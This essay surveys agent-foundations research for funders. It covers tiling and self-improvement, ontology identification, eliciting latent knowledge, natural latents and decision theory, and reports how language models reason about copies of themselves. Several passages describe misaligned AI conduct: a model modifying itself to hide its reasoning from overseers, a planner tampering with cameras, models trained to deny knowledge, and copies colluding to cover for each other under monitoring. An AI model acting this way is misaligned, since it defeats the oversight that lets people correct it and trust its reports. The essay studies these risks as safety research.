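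*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this requirement. If the agent undervalues its future choice by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, then modifying itself can look better than not doing so by at most ε. Under further conditions, the average error of an agent that keeps learning shrinks to zero. But rare errors can continue forever even when the average shrinks to zero. For example, an agent that errs in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 20 errors in its first million rounds. A single error could do lasting harm if it permanently removed a safeguard.

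The theorems don't cover that danger. The strongest one applies only if each modification changes just one response and doesn't trigger others. Demski and colleagues expect to loosen this limit but not remove it, because an agent that learns from experience can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change.

The assumption about outward behaviour also fits current practice poorly. A company that reads a model's reasoning and retrains the model after finding something alarming penalises it for how it thinks. A capable agent in that position could have a reason to modify itself, perhaps to hide its reasoning, and the theorems would not apply.

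### How urgent the problem is

Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but studied proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning. Companies judge a new model by running tests and counting failures, and Löb's theorem doesn't rule out 99% confidence based on those tests. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano accepted that reasoning under logical uncertainty raises open philosophical questions, but doubted that stable self-improvement deserved so much attention as a safety problem.

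His arguments shifted Fallenstein's view. In *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, Fallenstein leaned towards building an agent about as good as humans at mathematical philosophy and letting it improve itself a few dozen times. The resulting agent would then devise a framework reliable enough for unlimited self-improvement, so people would need only enough trust to cover those first few dozen improvements.

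The problem is worth reviving because those steps may have begun. AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, so today's models partly build their successors. Tests are also weaker evidence about agents than about bridges, because an agent may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for applicants to a research mentoring programme, says more generally that intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, often deliberately.

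One participant in the discussion of Demski's call for collaborators suggested a compromise, letting the AI become very powerful but keeping its learning algorithm fixed. Researchers might then find it easier to argue that the AI will end up with the right properties. Demski replied that a system trained by an algorithm nobody fully understands may contain agents with their own views about self-improvement. So a company cannot avoid the problem just by forbidding its models to edit their weights.

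For ordinary software, proofs may be more practical than critics expected. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a system in which a language model can propose changes to the interpreter that runs a program, but must attach a Lean proof that everything that worked before still works. A small trusted checker admits or rejects each change. In one example, the checker accepts a rule that makes "2 3 4" mean 2 × 3 × 4, because addition still works as before, and rejects one that would double every numerical result. The system can change its own rules for admission, but only with approval from the level above. This approach could protect the code around a model, but it helps much less with the weights, because nobody can write "still has good intentions" as a condition for Lean to check.

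### What survives the objection

If agents don't act only on proofs, two questions remain: what evidence should make one trained system trust another, and how much of the original safety criterion is lost over many generations. Suppose each succession independently has some small chance of losing the criterion. The chance that it survives them all is then:

| Chance of loss at each step | After 10 steps | After 30 steps | After 1,000 steps |
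|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 90% |

Fallenstein's few dozen steps look manageable if people can keep the risk near 0.1% at each step. But testing alone could hardly establish a risk as low as 0.01%, because a company would have to watch about 30,000 independent successions without a failure to be 95% confident of it. The company would also need an argument based on how the systems work, which a theory of trust could supply.

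Gradual drift is harder to notice than sudden failure. If each system accepts a successor that scores up to 1% worse than itself on a safety test, the score can halve in 69 generations without anyone breaking the rule. Comparing every generation with the first prevents this, but an old test may reveal little about the safety of a system with new abilities. Some researchers have begun to study drift directly. *Research agenda: Supervising AIs improving AIs* proposes ways to track how language models' behaviour changes over rounds of self-training, and benchmarks to test whether the models can modify themselves stably.

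The hardest version also involves goals that nobody can write down in full. Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an agent that can't state exactly what it wants will struggle to guarantee that a much smarter successor helps with it, even if the successor isn't malicious. AI developers are in that position.

Demski's own statement of the surviving problem seems to come closest to being precise. As MATS describes it, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, a second represents progress by AI, and the task is to find out when the first should trust the second. Both inductors have exact definitions, but the conditions for trust are still to be found. Two inductors with the same axioms will eventually agree on everything those axioms prove or refute, though perhaps far too late to help. On other statements they may disagree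 forever. A useful answer would have to specify what people can conclude in limited time about the questions they can't check, based on the ones they can.

### What the criteria recommend

The criteria favour work on when people should trust an AI much more than work on the general theory of trust between AIs. People could leave the general theory to a trustworthy AI, as Fallenstein proposed, but before any hand-over they need at least a partial answer about when to trust one.

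New researchers could make a noticeable difference because Demski works almost alone, though LessWrong lists a small tiling result by James Payor from May 2025. But Demski expects it will be a long time before tiling theorems yield advice that isn't obvious, and he thinks even a full solution for logically uncertain agents might reveal little about when humans should trust AI. The theorems also apply poorly to trained networks, and so far builders can adopt only tests for drift.

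A funder should not fund work on the purely Löbian version. Demski and colleagues' theorems are short and explicit enough for AI agents to formalize in Lean, so a funder could spend a modest compute budget on checking them, looking for weaker assumptions, and finding unsafe agents that satisfy the current ones. Experiments on drift can start now and need machine-learning engineers more than theorists. The question about two inductors needs one or two people who can judge definitions. Demski's advice to applicants is a good guide to choosing them. He looks for philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, since a strong mathematician without philosophical skill may struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are worth having.

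## Keeping a goal when the model of the world changes

A successor may also understand the world better than its maker did, and a goal written in the maker's terms may refer to nothing in the successor's model. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* works through such an ontological crisis for an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that are each bound to four other carbon atoms.

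Suppose the programmers know chemistry but no nuclear physics. In the agent's model, every atom is a basic object with a number for its type and a list of the atoms it is bound to. Carbon is type 6, and the utility function counts the type 6 objects that are bound to exactly four others of type 6. The agent then adopts a better model, which contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no objects of type 6, so the count is now zero whatever the agent does.

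A sensible person would decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, and go on making diamonds. But they would still have to choose whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The old goal doesn't specify this. Arbital compares the choice to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of a person's mental abilities but not others. More physics or biology won't settle such questions, because the answers depend on what people value.

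The obvious ways around the problem don't work well. If the programmers allow only models made of indivisible atoms, the agent will explain nuclear experiments by supposing that a giant computer, itself made of such atoms, is simulating nuclear physics. It will then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer. If the goal is to see diamonds through a webcam, the agent can hold up pictures of diamonds. The agent could ask its programmers what they meant, but it would first have to find them in the new model. "Programmer" may be as hard to locate there as "carbon".

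An agent could also face this problem long before it discovers new physics, just by finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

### Carrying the goal across with a map

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to translate the goal automatically. Each model is a finite list of hidden states, with probabilities for how every action changes the state and for what the sensors show in each state. The method looks for a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state *s* is then an average of the old utilities:

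U_new(s) = φ(t₁ | s) × U_old(t₁) + φ(t₂ | s) × U_old(t₂) + …

To choose φ, the agent also looks for a second map in the opposite direction. With good maps, it can translate a state into the other model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as it would by making the prediction in the original model. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc's method measures the mismatches with a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, adds them up, and picks the two maps with the smallest total.

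In de Blanc's test, an agent wanted to stand at the right end of a corridor. It believed the corridor had four squares, then learned that it had five. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. The agent kept its goal because only the right end had a utility of 1.

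A smaller example shows where the method becomes arbitrary. An agent thinks a lamp is either off (utility 0) or on (utility 1). Its sensor reports light or dark, and for simplicity, the lamp never changes state. The agent then learns that "on" covers two states, dim and bright, and that the sensor reports light in both. The best map sends both to "on", so each gets a utility of 1, which seems reasonable.

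Now suppose that the agent instead discovers a flickering state, in which the sensor reports light half the time. Two maps tie for the smallest mismatch:

| State in the new model | Utility under the first map | Utility under the second map |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | 0 |
| Steady light | 1 | 1 |
| Flickering | 0.21 | 0.79 |

An even split would match the sensor perfectly, but it would make "flickering" harder to recover when the agent translates back, so the total mismatch would be larger. The utility the agent assigns to flickering lamps therefore depends on where its search starts. Both answers could also be badly wrong. An owner with epilepsy might consider a flickering lamp much worse than a dark one, but the method can only average old utilities, so it can never produce a utility below 0.

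De Blanc presented the method as a first attempt. It applies only to finite models that share the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation when the models are large.

### Finding out what a trained network knows

Nobody writes down a trained network's model of the world, so people don't know where in it to look for the things they care about. The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns this into a problem about questioning an AI. It describes a network that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The network has to represent the tampering to predict the video correctly, but the tampering doesn't appear on the screen. The problem is to train the network to report the tampering. The Center describes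 the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and relates it closely to the diamond problem.

The natural approach is to train the network on questions that people can answer, but two ways of answering would score perfectly. A *direct translator* reports what the network's own model represents, and a *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when people are mistaken, and then nobody can supply the right answer for training. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training doesn't reward telling the truth over telling people what they already believe. Favouring simpler ways of answering might not help, because a direct translator may have to translate from a very large and sophisticated network.

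By 2024 the Alignment Research Center had stopped pursuing most of the approaches in the original report. It turned to mechanistic estimators, which it still regards as part of the same agenda. Other researchers began experimenting on language models. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Mallen and Belrose showed in 2024 that linear probes, which take weighted sums of a network's internal activations, could recover correct answers even when the model's output was wrong.

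In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In every setting, the best technique for uncovering such secrets was to have the model continue a reply that somebody else had begun, which requires no access to the model's internals. The approach in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) is to train a model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good, and then have it answer as though an ideal evaluator were checking.

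These experiments are good evidence that models can hold information they don't report, but much weaker evidence that anyone can extract facts no human knows. Cywiński and colleagues planted the secrets themselves, so they could tell when a technique had worked. If a model knows more than its examiners, a human simulator would pass the same kind of test.

### When two models must share a concept

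Another approach is to ask which concepts are certain to survive a change of model. In *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different *latent variables*, quantities that an agent infers instead of observing. A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

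Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Mediation means that once you know Λ, seeing one part gives you no further information about the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In that condition, H is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Λ after you see one part.

For example, suppose a bag holds two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 10% of the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time. Alice draws a coin and flips it in two batches of 1,000. She can identify the kind of coin with near certainty from either batch alone, and once she knows the kind, the first batch doesn't help her predict the second. The kind of coin is therefore a natural latent, for all practical purposes.

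Bob may describe the coin differently, perhaps by where its maker put the weight. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's variable satisfies mediation, it must determine Alice's. Either batch reveals the kind of coin, so the two batches have that information in common, and everything they have in common must come through Bob's variable. If Bob's variable is natural too, the two variables can be computed from each other.

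They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the whole first batch as his variable, since seeing that batch again tells someone who already knows it nothing more about the second. Alice's variable must then be computable from the first batch alone. The same argument applies to the second batch, so her variable must be computable from either batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

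Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly. If Bob's variable violates mediation by at most ε_med bits, and at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's remain after seeing either part, then

H(Alice's variable | Bob's variable) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate these errors for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol notes whether heads or tails came up more often in the first 1,000 flips. Someone who sees only the second 1,000 flips can almost always guess her result, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, which make up about 6% of the possibilities. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches, so knowing it should leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result. Knowing Carol's result still leaves a lot of uncertainty about the bias.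 Coins that land heads 60% and 95% of the time will almost always give her the same result, though their second batches will look very different.

The theorem offers some reassurance about diamonds. You can tell whether a stone is diamond by examining either half of it, so any later physics that fully explains what the two halves have in common must contain enough information to tell whether it is diamond. But the theorem only guarantees that a translation exists, and somebody still has to find it inside a network. It also assumes that the agents make the same predictions and divide the world into the same two parts. The first assumption is fragile, as Wentworth acknowledged in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024).

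### A false proof and its replacement

An older version of the theory used a weaker redundancy condition, in which seeing the second part adds nothing to what you can learn about the variable from the first. Suppose that mirrors fog up at exactly the temperatures at which people lose their goose pimples. You can then learn as much about the temperature from a mirror as from bare skin, but you can't learn the exact temperature from either. The temperature therefore meets the weaker condition but not the stricter one, while whether it is warm enough for fog meets both.

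Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a variable approximately meets the weaker conditions, another variable meets the stricter ones with errors at most some constant *C* times as large. After four months of work they published a proof in August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but one step was wrong and they couldn't fix it. A year later Lorell, who had found earlier language models of little use for new ideas, spent about a month getting newer ones to write a proof in Lean, and they produced one with *C* = 1,771.

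That number is too large to be useful. If the original errors total 0.01 bits, the new variable's errors are only guaranteed to stay below 17.7 bits. Other people, also using AI, soon brought *C* below 7, which reduces the limit to 0.07 bits, and showed that *C* must be more than 2. One of them doubted that the result mattered much to the wider theory.

### Condensation

Natural latents concern one shared variable at a time, but people organise their knowledge into many overlapping concepts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) covers this case. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) using the example of an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to carry as few pages as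 possible.

Suppose fluid mechanics takes 30 pages, population dynamics takes 20, and both need the same 10 pages on differential equations:

| Arrangement | Pages for fluids | Pages for populations | Pages for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook with everything | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A self-contained notebook for each subject | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Two subject notebooks and a shared one on differential equations | 40 | 30 | 60 |

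The third arrangement, which treats differential equations as a separate concept, is at least as good as the others whatever the visitor asks. Eisenstat proved that if two agents organise the answers to the same questions nearly perfectly in this sense, their concepts must approximately correspond. *Elementary Condensation* (2026) summarises the claim by saying that there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are. That answer still depends on which questions the agents start with, and a superhuman agent may be interested in different ones.

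Demski also points out that some data can't be organised nearly perfectly, that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed, and that its rule for fetching notebooks is hard to justify except by its results. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) begins to survey possible next steps.

### Evidence that different models share concepts

Wentworth and Lorell argue that minds converge on similar concepts in practice. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean. Researchers have found structures inside neural networks that match human concepts, and engineers can successfully merge parts of different networks. Huh and colleagues concluded in 2024 that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. But many of these networks learned from similar human data, which may explain much of the agreement.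 Networks trained on different kinds of data would be a better test.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which turn a language model's activations into explanations in ordinary language. To the extent that they are accurate, human words can describe much of what current models represent. The explanations may be least reliable for concepts that have no human name.

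Theory gives mixed support. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) study a training method that makes a network represent related observations similarly while keeping its representations distributed like a bell curve. They prove that, for a broad class of simple worlds, the network recovers the underlying variables, each as a weighted sum of its internal numbers. Within that class, the guarantee holds only when the variables follow a bell curve. It doesn't cover whether someone has tampered with a camera, because that is a yes-or-no fact.

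### Whether language models have already solved the problem

Some researchers think that language models have made the problem easy. These models learned human concepts from human writing, and people can query them as much as they like. A programmer could look for the best match between a language model's concepts and an agent's, then ask people about any matches still in doubt. An agent that needs to know what counts as diamond could query the language model.

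This probably works for most ordinary words today, but it may fail once a system's knowledge exceeds ours. The match is most reliable where people have supplied examples. In unfamiliar cases, several matches may fit equally well, as they did for the flickering lamp. A language model trained on human writing may also predict what people would say about such a case, as a human simulator does.

*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle. Suppose a method could extend a human concept to every new case using only people's answers to factual questions. If getting the new cases right requires understanding human values, where did that understanding come from? One reader answered that it came from assuming the concept has a true boundary. That assumption seems fair for whether a camera has been tampered with, but for carbon-14 or chimpanzees there may be no boundary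 until people choose one.

### Which parts deserve support

People need to be able to tell a direct translator from a human simulator before hand-over, because afterwards they will depend on reports they can't check. They can decide later what their values imply about newly discovered physics, since a corrigible AI could explain the discovery and leave the decision to them. Research on what models know also applies directly to trained networks, and companies have an obvious use for it. But Anthropic and others already do this research, while Arb Research could name only five people working on the theory, so more money would probably make a bigger difference to the theory.

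Natural latents and condensation now have statements precise enough for AI to work on, and the replacement proof shows that AI can settle some of them with few resources. A good first project would be to find a concept that meets the natural-latent conditions, within measured errors, in two networks trained on different kinds of data. Researchers could then check whether translating the concept between the networks still works in unusual cases, including ones where the networks' predictions differ slightly.

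Researchers could let a small agent discover more detailed physics in a simulated world, then compare what it pursues with what its makers wanted. AI agents could generate thousands of worlds like the one with the flickering lamp. Someone good at definitions would be most useful working out how an agent can recognise that several translations of its goal fit equally well, so that it asks its makers before acting on any of them.

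## Decision theory and logical counterfactuals

An agent with a clear goal and a good model of the world still has to work out what would happen if it chose each of its options. This is harder for software than for people, because others can copy a program, predict it or read its code. If a company runs thousands of copies of a trading agent, each copy in effect chooses for all of them. A rival who has the code can run it and see the agent's answer in advance. The agent must therefore work out what would follow if its algorithm had a different output. But a fixed program with a fixed input has only one possible output, so this is like asking what would follow if 91 were prime. Nobody has a satisfactory account of such logical counterfactuals.

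### The five-and-ten problem

MIRI illustrates the difficulty with a choice that nobody should get wrong. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. In a version from *Embedded Agency*, the agent knows its own code and spends a long but limited time looking for proofs of statements like this:

If I take the five, I get *x* dollars, and if I take the ten, I get *y* dollars.

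The agent takes the five if it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, and otherwise takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0". In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false.

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent will find.
2. The agent then sees that 5 is greater than 0 and takes the five.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half counts as true as well.
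4. So if P has such a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this by studying its own code.
5. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove P itself.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Every step is valid and the agent believes nothing false, but P is true only because the agent acts on it. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the problem to the rule "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". Under this rule, the agent wrongly treats a proof that it will do something as a reason to do it.

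Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the trap. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader who can mislead an agent that relies on a logical inductor's prices. In the case of the two bills, the trader bets heavily that taking the ten pays nothing, with the bet cancelled if the agent takes the five. The agent believes the resulting price and takes the five, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. One attempted fix is to have the agent occasionally choose at random, so that such bets sometimes count. This works for the two bills but can fail when the agent faces a copy of itself.

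### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

In the game used in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, two copies of a language model each decide whether to give up one point so that the other gets two. One copy's score is:

| | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

*Causal decision theory* compares the effects of each action and holds everything else fixed. If the other copy cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating earns 2*q* − 1 and defecting earns 2*q*. Defecting is always one point better, so both copies defect and score 0. *Evidential decision theory* treats the agent's choice as evidence about the other copy's choice. An agent that cooperates should expect its copy to cooperate too, for a score of 1, while one that defects should expect 0, so the agent cooperates.

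Now suppose both copies normally defect, but each independently tries cooperating in 1% of rounds. When one copy cooperates, the other is almost always defecting, so cooperation earns an average of −0.98. The random choices that stop the agent from settling for the five-dollar bill would here teach it not to cooperate.

Newcomb's problem replaces the copy with a predictor. An agent can take a closed box, or take that box and another containing $1,000. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who take one box average $990,000 and agents who take both average $11,000. A causal agent still takes both, because its choice can't change what is in the closed box.

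*Functional decision theory* evaluates each possible output of the agent's algorithm by assuming that output occurs everywhere the algorithm runs, including inside a copy or a predictor. It recommends cooperating with a copy and taking one box. It differs from evidential decision theory in the *smoking lesion*, an imaginary case where a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, but smoking itself is harmless. A simple evidential agent avoids smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the gene. A functional or causal agent smokes, since abstaining wouldn't change its genes.

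*Updateless decision theory*, which Demski's theorems about trust also use, chooses a policy as if the agent had not yet seen its evidence. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Once you see tails, paying only costs you $100, but before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes such an agent as counting both outcomes of the toss even after seeing one.

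| Theory | What it compares | Against a copy | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Effects of the action | Defect | Which causal model to use |
| Evidential | What the action is evidence for | Cooperate | What to expect from an action the agent is certain it won't take |
| Functional | Outputs of the algorithm wherever it runs | Cooperate | What else changes with the output, and what counts as the same algorithm |
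| Updateless | Whole policies, before any evidence | Cooperate | Which prior to use, and how much known mathematics to ignore |

All four theories recommend taking the $10 bill if someone supplies the missing piece. For the causal theory, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes structural equations, a standard tool in statistics. Each variable has an equation, and to find the effect of an action you replace the action's equation and keep the others. Setting the action to "take the ten" then gives $10.

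The functional theory would need similar equations connecting mathematical facts, and nobody knows how to write them. Suppose an agent takes the ten only if some distant digit of pi is even, and the digit is odd. The equations would have to settle whether, if the agent had taken the ten, the digit would have been even or the agent would have broken its own rule. If the agent has also bet on the digit, it needs the answer to work out how much it would gain by taking the ten.

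*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that much of the dispute is about commitment. It keeps the recommendations of the newer theories but explains them as cooperation with one's past self. This framing is useful to a designer, who chooses what to build before the agent meets any copies or predictors. But the designer still has to work out what each possible design would earn, and that requires evaluating counterfactuals.

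### Programs that read each other's code

Exact answers are possible when two programs can read each other's code before they play. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then a single extra comment in the code would prevent cooperation. A more robust program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If there were a proof that two such programs both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists. With enough time to search, the programs find it, and each gains a point through the same reasoning that costs the other agent five dollars.

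A program that always defects gains nothing from this opponent, because there is no sound proof that the defecting program will cooperate. Neither player can do better by submitting a different program, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*. AI agents could extend Duclaux and colleagues' Lean version of this theory.

Nobody can prove how a large language model will behave in this way, but the models may know that they are similar. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define an equilibrium for such players. A player who considers changing strategy assumes that the other makes the same change with probability *b*. In the game above, switching from defection to cooperation costs one point and brings in two with probability *b*, so it pays if *b* is more than ½. Kundu and colleagues also prove that each player in such an equilibrium falls short of the best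 common strategy by at most

R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹),

where *R* is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs and *n* is the number of players. With *R* = 3 and *b* = 0.95, the limit is 0.15 points for two players. For ten players and the same range of payoffs it is 1.1, so the guarantee becomes weak in large groups.

A similarity score is also easy to misread. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the other player makes the same choice as you. If it otherwise makes the opposite choice, cooperating earns 0.2 on average and defecting earns 0.8. If it otherwise always defects, cooperating still earns 0.2 but defecting earns 0. The best choice therefore depends on what the other player does in the remaining 40% of cases, which the score leaves out.

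### Dai's open questions

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that he wasn't sure the theory was on the right track. He listed seven open problems and knew of no definitive solution to any of them. One is how to define logical counterfactuals so that they lead to reasonable decisions. Another is how humans should reason about whether their choices are correlated with other people's, since they can't read their own source code.

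The theory also assumes an agent whose goals don't depend on which copy it is. Someone about to enter a copying machine might care equally about the two people who will come out, but afterwards each of them may care more about itself. Dai asks what humans with such values should do.

Another puzzle arises when agents can't tell which theory others use. Suppose 90% of a population is updateless, 10% is causal, and random pairs play the game above once. The updateless agents cooperate and average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 points. The causal agents defect and average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. A causal agent in this population has no reason to become updateless, which weakens the claim that updateless decision theory improves on causal decision theory.

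One reply is that the causal agents profit from others mistaking them for cooperators, which is useful whatever your decision theory. But they would lose this advantage if they made up 90% of the population, because the updateless minority would defect too and everyone would get nothing. Another reply is that no theory can be best in every population. This seems right, and it means researchers can't find the correct theory just by holding a tournament. Dai later called the situation "way more confusing" than a choice among variants of functional decision theory.

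### Whether the problem can wait

A corrigible AI doesn't need to settle these questions before it can help people. Its makers can ask it to study them, compare its answers over many years and change its decision theory if they are persuaded. The questions are also hard to research now. As a participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* pointed out, formalizing them must make them tractable while keeping them relevant to AI. Without an agreed list of properties that logical counterfactuals should have, a prover has nothing definite to prove. An elegant definition might still give the wrong answer about the digit of pi, and no one can yet say which answer is wrong.

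The main argument against waiting is that AI systems may make commitments they can't take back. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of the theory, uses the example of blackmail. Someone who would pay to avoid exposure invites blackmail, while someone who would certainly refuse does not, so potential victims have a reason to commit to refusing. But blackmailers have a reason to commit first to carrying out their threats, even against people who refuse.

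Suppose two AI systems are dividing 100 units of some resource. Each can stay flexible or commit irrevocably to demanding 90. Two flexible systems split the units equally. A flexible system gives in to a committed one and keeps 10, and two committed systems fight and get nothing. If the chance that the other has committed is *p*, committing yields an average of 90(1 − *p*) units and staying flexible yields 50 − 40*p*. Committing is better whenever *p* is below 80%. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other has committed, both will commit and get nothing.

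Advising a system to reflect for longer could put it at a disadvantage. If it works out that its rival will stand firm, it has a reason to give in, so it may do better to commit before working this out. Dai's list includes this version of the problem, in which it matters who thinks of something first as well as who acts first.

Still, developers can reduce the danger without a complete theory. They can forbid their agents from making irrevocable commitments, and a system that its owners can rewrite will struggle to make one. But a rival's AI could still commit first, and companies might want their own agents to be able to make such commitments because it would help them bargain. Research on limiting commitments is therefore much more urgent than work on the correct definition of a counterfactual.

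### How language models reason about copies and predictors

Language models' answers already lean toward particular decision theories. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found in December 2024 that more capable models were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The major models of early 2026 all took one box and also chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, the combination that functional decision theory recommends. When asked directly, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose that theory 100 times out of 100.

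They also understand the theories well. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions in DTBench, a test of reasoning about copies and predictions. It has 407 multiple-choice questions with objectively correct answers, and according to Epoch AI, random guessing would get 40% of them right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 got 98%.

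Another 130 questions measure which theory a model favours, and these are harder to interpret. A commenter on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gave the example of an assistant that notices a program will make an agent behave more causally. Asked whether the assistant must warn the programmer, Claude Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. This counts as a causal answer, but a supporter of evidential decision theory could easily agree with it.

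Models' choices in games vary more than their stated views. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to their opponent in a prisoner's dilemma, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. Six of the nine never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 peaked at 80% similarity, where it cooperated in 70% of its answers, but it never cooperated at higher levels.

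The models mostly cooperated for their own benefit and seldom mentioned the welfare of both players. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise. A dishonest agent might therefore get these models to cooperate just by claiming to resemble them.

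Training can unintentionally change a model's decision theory. In the experiment on Kimi K2.6, the trainers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and graded each answer by its average score against the others. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, the cooperators average −0.07 and the defectors 1.07. Training reinforces answers that score above the group's average, so it favours defection, even though every answer would score 1 if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all 16 defected.

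After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct one. On the 130 questions about attitudes, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and two moved the other way. Kimi never agreed before training that cooperating with a twin is irrational, but afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. The researchers had made the effect as easy to observe as possible and don't know how large it would be in a company's ordinary training. But companies train models in settings with several agents, where a weaker version of the same pressure could arise.

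These findings make the practical side of decision theory more important, since developers may already be choosing their models' decision theories by accident. It isn't clear which theory they should choose. Cooperation between copies could prevent price wars and conflicts, but it could also lead a model to cover up for a copy whose work it is supposed to check. A safety team that uses one instance to monitor another might prefer a model that treats its copies as strangers.

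### Whether AI can do the philosophy

If AI will be left to settle decision theory later, it has to be good at philosophy. Dai moved from decision theory to *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. In his 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organisation, he discusses whether AI's wisdom will inevitably lag behind its skill at coding, mathematics and science, and whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with questions about the long-run future. If both are true, competence at philosophy is the neglected problem, and decision theory is one of many fields that depend on it.

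The best measurements support part of this worry. Cooper and colleagues had experts rate 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, then compared models' ratings with theirs. The best models scored well below the highest score possible given the experts' disagreements, even though models had nearly solved DTBench. Working out what a theory recommends is evidently much easier for them than judging an argument for it. But the gap was closing, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated in August that models would approach the limit in about a year, which is soon enough to matter even if hand-over comes in 2027.

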